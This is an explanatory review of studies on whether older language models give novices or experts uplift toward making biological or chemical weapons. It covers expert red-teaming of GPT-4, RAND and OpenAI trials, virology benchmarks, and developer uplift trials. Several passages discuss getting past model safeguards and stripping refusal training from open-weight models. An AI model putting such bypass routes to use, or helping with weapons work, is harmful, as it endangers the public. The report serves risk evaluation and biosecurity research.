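# Whether Older Language Models Can Already Guide Users Through Making Chemical or Biological Agents

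## What the claim means and how it could be tested

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. That text includes a great deal of published chemistry and biology, and since 2023 developers and outside researchers have tested whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The claim considered here is that some older models can already guide a user through making one. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes this claim about three models from 2024. If it is right, safeguards on future models would address only part of the risk, because people already have copies of some older models on their own computers.

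### Why a wrong answer can look expert

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, until they capture patterns in the text. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using chosen examples and feedback on the model's answers. Neither stage installs a list of checked facts, so the same learned patterns can produce a fluent, technical-sounding paragraph whether or not its content is true.

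Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models would produce some falsehoods even if their training text contained no errors. The problem is worst for isolated facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked one model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that post-training does not fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess sometimes earns a point. A technical detail that appears in one obscure publication is probably more like an isolated fact, such as a birthday, than a regular pattern, such as a spelling rule.

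Asking the model how sure it is helps only a little. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and other 2024 models, on general question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they got 79% right. The gap was much wider on harder questions. On the hardest version of a life-expectancy task, stated confidence averaged 34% when the true chance of being right was under 10%. On easy questions, the models were underconfident.

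Users may not catch the mistakes either. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer with no explanation or sources agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time and with right ones 67% of the time. The researchers attributed this reversal to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong. But a novice (someone with little or no laboratory experience) asking about unfamiliar technical work also faces hard questions and has few ways to check the reply.

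### Three kinds of older model

An older model is one its developer has since replaced. What that means in practice varies a lot.

Developers still offer some models they have replaced. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI plans to end API access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. As long as a model runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can monitor its use, block dangerous requests or answers with a separate system called a classifier, or turn the model off.

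Other models are withdrawn. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired on 28 October 2025. However, cloud companies that run Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates. Anthropic also keeps the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, cannot recall the weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how copies spread quickly and irreversibly, with no central way to monitor them. Filters outside the model protect only the copies whose operators keep those filters running. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls safety training inside the model the only mitigation that still applies after release.

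The three models that Brent and McKelvey used now each fall into a different group. A finding about Claude 3.5 Sonnet has become mostly historical for the general public, but the same finding about Llama 3.1 still applies and will continue to.

### Five statements in one claim

"The model can guide a user" might mean that a chatbot failed to refuse, or that it enabled someone to make an agent they otherwise couldn't. Several other meanings fall between these two, and they need different evidence.

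| Short name | Statement | Study that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The model answers at all | Refusal tests; red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful output |
| Accuracy | The answer is correct | Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks); grading by experts |
| Completeness | The answer leaves out nothing essential | Expert review of a whole plan or conversation |
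| Usability | A novice can act on the answer | Observation of novices at work, ideally in a laboratory trial on a harmless task |
| Uplift | The novice does better than with the internet alone | A controlled trial with an internet-only group |

The statements rise in strength, but a stronger one doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a patchy answer could still help a novice more than a search engine would. Showing that a model answers is not enough to show that a novice would succeed.

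Red-teaming is good at showing that a model will produce harmful content. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that it usually doesn't check whether a person could use that content, or what the same person could have found with an ordinary search. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its guide to evaluation methods that benchmarks are repeatable and comparable across models. However, they test the model without a user.

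A low benchmark score is also hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that readers often cannot tell whether a weak result comes from missing ability, poor prompting or safeguards that testers did not try hard enough to bypass. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can therefore give a capable model a low score. This matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because the ability may remain if someone removes the refusal training.

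Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with a model or with the internet alone, then compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition, the model working alone, to show whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on its output. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that members of the control group may secretly use AI, which would shrink the measured difference.

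Weapons research faces a bigger limitation because researchers cannot ask participants to make a weapon, and even a study of AI assistance in weapons development may conflict with national security law or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers often use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills. Someone then has to judge, without a trial to settle the question, how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the harmful one.

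The alternative is to have people write plans without carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind at Amazon, with 527 non-experts, a pre-release model and an internet-only comparison group. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Graders rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones. Yet the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field, so a finding that a model gives expert-level advice is separate from a finding that it improves novices' performance.

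However, the bar for a "material" gain was high. The gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Some non-technical gains in revised chemical plans came close. The negative results therefore don't rule out gains that fell short of this bar. They also concern a pre-release model with its own strengths and gaps, so they don't apply directly to the models of 2024.

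### The barriers that text can reach

Making and using a chemical or biological weapon requires intent, knowledge, materials, hands-on skill, the ability to work at sufficient scale, and a means of delivery. Text mainly provides knowledge. It can also inform planning around materials, scale and delivery, but it cannot supply the physical items. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as significant obstacles for novices.

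Uplift studies mostly assume intent. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a fictional attacker's motives and a target, which is a sensible way to measure what willing people could plan but not how many people are willing.

Specialists disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill limits users. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity group SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as protection. Nine days later, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported that models had often given novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding participants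 back. Bad advice is a particularly important limit for older models. Newer models may correct it, but an older model's errors remain an obstacle unless someone retrains the model or the user finds better information elsewhere.

### How to read a measured gain

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents that organisations use the term differently. Some apply it to any improvement in human performance, others only to improvements on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions.

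Take an abstract trial in which 15 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without one. The risk ratio is the first success rate divided by the second:

15% ÷ 10% = 1.5

The absolute gain is 15% − 10%, or 5 percentage points. Both the gain and the ratio are needed, because a ratio of 1.5 would also describe a rise from 2 successes in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a much smaller change in how many people succeed.

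If the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap of five or more successes, in either direction, about a third of the time with groups of this size. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, so this one is not. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 3.2, so the model might have lowered the success rate by about 30% or tripled it. "Not significant" here means that the trial was too small to tell whether the model helped.

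The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. A trial needs nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%. For a fivefold rise, from 10% to 50%, about 30 people per group give a 95% chance of detection, the statistical power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. A small trial can therefore be quite informative about large uplift but leave the question of moderate uplift unresolved.

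Researchers disagree about what standard of evidence to require. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and they want anyone claiming safety to show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which guards against false alarms but makes real uplift harder to confirm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a small pilot, rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies in favour of describing how AI changes what people do. Description helps explain why people fail, but it is a poor substitute for estimating the size of the effect. Reporting the ratio with its interval avoids most of this disagreement.

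The ratio is undefined when nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, because that means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model may have enabled something previously impossible. It deserves attention, but if only one person in the group with the model succeeds, that could easily be luck.

### Twenty steps in a row

Errors also compound over long procedures. If a model advises correctly on each step of a hypothetical twenty-step task 95% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance that all twenty pieces of advice are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. A difference of four percentage points per step, which would be barely visible on a benchmark chart, more than doubles the chance that all the advice is correct.

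The 36% figure is the chance that all the advice is correct, not a user's chance of success. Users notice errors, ask again and check other sources. If they caught and fixed half of the wrong advice, the effective accuracy would be 97.5% per step and the chance of a fully correct set would rise to about 60%. Some errors are harmless. Errors may also cluster, because a model that misunderstands one step may get related steps wrong too. For the same accuracy per step, clustering leaves more runs with no errors. Other factors missing from the calculation lower the chance of success. The model may leave out a step, a novice may botch a correct instruction, and a suspicious user may "correct" advice that was right.

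## The first tests, 2023 and 2024

The first public tests were of GPT-4 and other 2023 chatbots, which their developers replaced long ago. The results don't apply directly to the models of 2024, let alone 2026. But disputes that began then still affect how people interpret newer evidence. They are about whether a chatbot adds anything to what a search engine provides, and who benefits most from using one.

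### Expert testers and a classroom exercise

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a report published with a model that includes its safety test results). Their fields ranged from law and education to chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks. Only some of them tested whether the model could give people the information they would need to develop, acquire or disperse unconventional weapons. The experts tried early versions with few safeguards as well as versions closer to the public one.

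Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that the testers spent 10 to 40 hours each. They came away with different opinions. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, said there was already a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked mostly with a version that lacked the safety training, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, "I didn't think it was that scary." However, she had looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data rather than chemistry.

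OpenAI concluded that information is only one of several things a weapons maker needs, but that GPT-4 could change what information such a person has. It expected the main danger to come from saving time, because the model could find obscure public material and explain it to a non-expert. These conclusions rested on expert judgement rather than measurement. Gaulkin noted that no one had rigorously compared the model's speed with that of other ways of searching, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds that the testers did not try to estimate how likely misuse was.

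In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students with no scientific training had one hour to investigate whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that once someone credibly identified agents that could cause a pandemic, language models would put them within reach of many people, including those with hardly any laboratory experience.

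A one-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise involved only three groups of three or four students and did not compare chatbots with the internet. It could show that chatbots would respond, but not that the students learned more than they would have from a search engine, or that a novice could act on the answers.

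In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink acknowledged that it was still an open question whether models beat search engines. Sandbrink thought current or future models might, because a model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner, and bring up a factor the user did not know to ask about. These reasons still come up in the debate.

Politicians responded before the question was answered. A news story in *Science* about the MIT exercise set off a wave of reports that reached senior policymakers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the declaration from the international summit Britain hosted in November 2023 expressed a similar concern. A US executive order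 of 30 October 2023 required companies to test the most advanced systems for this danger. In January 2024, the Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger*, the annual statement that accompanies its Doomsday Clock, described AI's potential to help people misuse biology as "far more apparent" than six months earlier. The first two controlled comparisons with the internet also came out that month.

### RAND's teams of mock attackers

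*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study in which RAND, an American policy research institute, had 45 people play attackers in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of the teams. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write an attack plan.

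Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged biological feasibility and four judged operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a low rating on either reduced it more than in an ordinary average. A plan rated 1 and 9 would score √(1 × 9) = 3 instead of 5. The experts first scored the plans alone, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and gave their final ratings.

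Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time, so the result was far from statistically significant. Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was significant. The experts did not rate any team's plan satisfactory.

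The chat logs and interviews help explain why the models added so little. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet. The other answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers and working around its safeguards. One team reported that the second model had provided the information they needed, but the team's plan scored the lowest of the 12.

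The study also included three extra teams. Two consisted of people with little experience of either biology or language models, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25 with access to a model. RAND had no internet-only team of similar people to compare them with, and that comparison matters most for judging what a chatbot does for a novice. Without it, nobody can say whether the models helped these two teams a little, did nothing or made things worse.

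The third extra team, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the best of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's diligent reading of published research, not to the model. The score may also be too high, because only four experts rated the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model.

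### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were at student level and had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

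Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process so that nobody could assemble the answers into a single procedure. An outside specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second one confirmed the grades. On scales of 1 to 10, accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

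| Mean gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI summed them up as "at most a mild uplift". It also cautioned that the gain in completeness might have arisen because language models produce long answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

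OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, although it had predicted a year earlier that saving time would be the main danger. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since each task took only 20 to 30 minutes and left little time to save. A model might still shorten a search that would otherwise take weeks.

The accuracy scores also hide how close participants came to a correct procedure. If a participant missed an early step, later steps in the same category earned nothing. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that someone with one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. The rule makes sense for a procedure in which an early failure ruins the rest, but a person who could find and fix that one mistake is much closer to succeeding than a person who knows nothing.

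### Two studies of different things

The two tests differ in almost every part of their design, so comparing their results is a poor way to decide which is right.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked | Teams of three | Individuals |
| Time allowed | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
| Task | One complete attack plan | Five separate research tasks |
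| Model | Two unnamed models with safeguards | Public GPT-4 for students, a research-only version for experts |
| Average difference with a model | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale |

The row on models probably matters most. OpenAI trained the research-only version to answer dangerous questions directly, and let only vetted experts use it, under supervision in a secure facility. RAND's participants had to deal with refusals. So RAND tested what people could get from a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, while the expert half of OpenAI's study came closer to testing what information the model contained.

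In OpenAI's study, too, the experts had a more compliant model than the students. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second count, made with GPT-4, showed a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. The difference in models could help explain why the experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. Some readers took that result to mean that a person needs expertise to benefit from a chatbot, which may also be true. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, partly because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

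OpenAI partly fixed this problem in its next round of tests, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. This design lets researchers separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise.

The distinction matters particularly for older models because someone who removes the refusal training from an open-weight model is in a position more like that of OpenAI's experts than that of RAND's teams. RAND's result therefore offers little reassurance about such models, even if it fairly reflected what people could do with the chatbots of 2023.

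### What the small numbers could not rule out

Many readers took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". In April 2024, for example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson on the Risks of Premature Regulation*. The article presented the RAND report as essentially reversing RAND's earlier tone, and as part of a shift among experts towards the view that language models do not significantly help anyone carry out an attack.

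The data cannot support that conclusion. RAND's main comparison involved 36 people but produced only 12 plans to score, four without a model and eight with one. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The models might therefore have made plans clearly worse or improved them by nearly as much as GPT-4 improved the answers of OpenAI's experts, though this comparison is rough because the scales differ. Mouton and colleagues also listed reasons why the study might have missed a real effect, including participants who were too unlike actual attackers.

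OpenAI had 25 people in each of its four groups. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. An effect of that size would put the average person with the model ahead of 79% of the internet-only group. A model could have a smaller effect and still be quite useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects.

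OpenAI then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would have to reach 0.5%. The correction guards against false positives, since ten independent tests of a useless tool have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had run a single test on total accuracy with no correction.

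Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the single test was the right one because the study was designed to answer one question, whether people do better with a model. The correction is meant for researchers who test many questions in search of a significant result. Marcus has the stronger argument, at least on the main question.

Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to winning five coin flips in a row, a 1-in-32 event. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain slightly better biologists would tend to lead on every one. Marcus also noted that on one task four of 25 experts with the model reached a high score, against one of 25 without it. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test,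 a standard method for small counts. Marcus was right to propose a larger group of experts and a single test fixed in advance.

GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts write somewhat more accurate answers. Whether that would have mattered in practice is unknown, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous.

### The sceptical reading and the reply

By December 2024, Peppin and colleagues had four studies to compare: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details. They concluded that current public models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also argued that getting information is an early step in a long process, and that no study had linked better information to success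 in the later steps.

The second argument is stronger. The first relies on the studies' failure to detect uplift, but they were too small for that to show there was little of it. The paper also slightly oversimplifies its table when it describes every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase. RAND's average went down, and the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The studies were not fully independent either, since one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four.

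Peppin and colleagues called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the danger, and they limited their conclusion to the models available at the time. They kept this position in the version they published at a conference in June 2025.

Researchers who were more worried replied that the models kept changing. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), published a month before the review, described work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard biological experiments. Los Alamos explained that the earlier GPT-4 evaluation had concentrated on written tasks. The review itself reported that OpenAI had judged that its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable non-experts to create one.

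In June 2025, the same month as the conference version, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. That forecast limits how long a conclusion about the chatbots of 2023 stays useful, though it doesn't refute the conclusion. None of the four studies in the review tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1, the 2024 models about which Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion a year later.

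## Models pass the experts on written tests, 2025 and 2026

The trials of early 2024 were too small to show how much chatbots helped, and developers soon replaced the models they tested. Benchmarks are much easier to repeat on each new model, and in 2025 researchers published one on which human experts did badly.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* (2025), SecureBio explains that it wanted to capture tacit knowledge, which exam-style questions usually miss.

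SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them together wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then discarded any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

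The best-known results come from tests in which each question has 4 to 10 statements. The person or model has to select every true statement and no false ones, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Guessing gives about a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

The human benchmark is 22.1%, the average score of virologists who answered questions matched to their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the full test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

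The all-or-nothing scoring widens the gap. If every question had five statements and mistakes on different statements were independent, a score of 22% would mean judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, because 0.74^5 is about 0.22. A score of 44% would mean judging about 85% correctly. o3's score is double, but its lead per statement would be about 11 percentage points, which is still substantial.

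### What it means to beat 94% of virologists

o3 was better than almost all of these virologists at picking the right diagnosis from a list. It was not reliable, since it got more than half of the questions wrong. The comparison also ruled out the thing virologists normally do when an experiment fails, which is to ask the people around them.

An answer counted as correct if a few virologists had agreed on it. SecureBio thinks models do well because they were trained on the writing of many specialists, which makes them good at finding the consensus. It found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. Experts average only 22% on the test, so it is hard to know whether the models or the key is right in those cases.

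AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published the week the test came out, warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The test alone can't support that conclusion, because no amateurs took part. An amateur would have to get far enough into an experiment to run into a problem, notice it and describe it well. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to that point. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a study with beginners.

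Earlier models' scores are more relevant to the question of older models than o3's score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist at troubleshooting. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, ahead of 75% of the virologists. Companies had therefore offered models with this ability for over a year before anyone published a test that could detect it. At least two such models were already public when Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk. The test results and that conclusion can both be right, because the test did not measure uplift.

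Models made similar progress on other tests. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Justen ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Several models matched or beat experts on other difficult tests, including one on planning molecular cloning. Because Justen used some of the VCT's own questions, the study is not fully independent confirmation of the VCT results.

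### Novices with models against novices with the internet

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, two universities and the data company Scale AI, released the missing study with novices. It compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes for most short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

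Ten participants, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the short questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one group.

People in the model group could use several models at once and check their answers against each other. The choices included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. All of these are now older models.

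Overall, novices with models did far better than those without. The odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group, was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong.

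| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

This is much stronger statistical evidence than the 2024 trials produced, because even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference. The main weakness is that the results for six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people. They answered about 200 different questions, which is enough to show that models helped them, but ten people is a small sample of novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most beginners at using them.

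SecureBio had removed from the VCT the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so a novice with a web search was bound to do badly on the rest. The fivefold gain holds for the remaining questions, but it overstates the gain on ordinary questions, some of which a search engine answers well.

Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design task, was the only task set on which the models didn't help. The researchers had given all the participants the key scientific paper for it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, a good part of what models offer a novice is finding and combining published material, as OpenAI had predicted in 2023. However, only about 15 people did this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

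Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. They scored 27.7% against 22.2% on the VCT, and 41.3% against 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparisons favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. The results show that a novice with a model can outscore an expert without one when the novice has more time. They don't cover experts with models, who would probably do better than either group.

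The study is also widely cited for finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker than it sounds because it counts everyone whose comments after each task showed no sign of such difficulty. An automated system labelled the comments, and it also recorded model refusals for 22% of participants when they were working without a model, so its labels are probably quite noisy.

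### Why models did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models. The gap was wide on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (49.2% to 25.3%) and on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions (60.5% to 42.2%).

The participants' comments help explain this. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Checking only helps people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Novices with models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time.

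The benchmark score a model gets working alone overstates what a novice currently gets out of it. But the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured could increase, because people could learn to use the same models better, or use software that asks several models and picks the best answer. This can happen years after a model's release, so an open-weight model could provide more uplift in 2028 than was measured in 2025, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

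Copying the model's answers is a good strategy only on a test, though, where someone else has already written the question, included all the relevant facts and made sure that an answer exists. In a real project, users have to work out what to ask and deal with the consequences of the half of the answers that are wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation between people and models is especially useful on open-ended questions. But some participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The leaked questions could account for some or all of the difference.

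None of these tests involved laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues write that whether performance on digital tasks carries over to the laboratory is an urgent open question. A separate trial with 153 novices tested this directly.

### Developers' planning trials

Developers have also asked people to write whole plans or procedures, which is closer to the task they worry about. The participants usually work with a version of the model without safeguards, as the experts did in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

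Few developers published human uplift trials at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. By then, OpenAI's trials with GPT-4 and GPT-4o were at least about a year old.

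Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports a trial in which people with doctorate-level expertise had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The group with the model averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 1.97 times the average of the group with only the internet. Because the participants were experts, the result is weak evidence about novices.

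Anthropic had decided in advance that a gain of more than 2 times would be an important warning sign. The result, 1.97 times, fell just short, but the groups of about ten people were too small to distinguish it from 1.8 or 2.1. The other warning sign was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8, and even one critical failure would probably ruin the protocol.

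Ratios from different trials are also hard to compare. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, the ratio was 1.82 and the average score was 0.498. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the average score was a third higher, but the ratio barely changed because the internet-only group also did better. Both groups in that trial had four days instead of two.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is the oldest model in this series. It improved experts' scores by a factor of 1.32 and left an average of 9.57 critical failures. Claude models from 2024 would probably have done no better on this task, although Anthropic reported no results for them.

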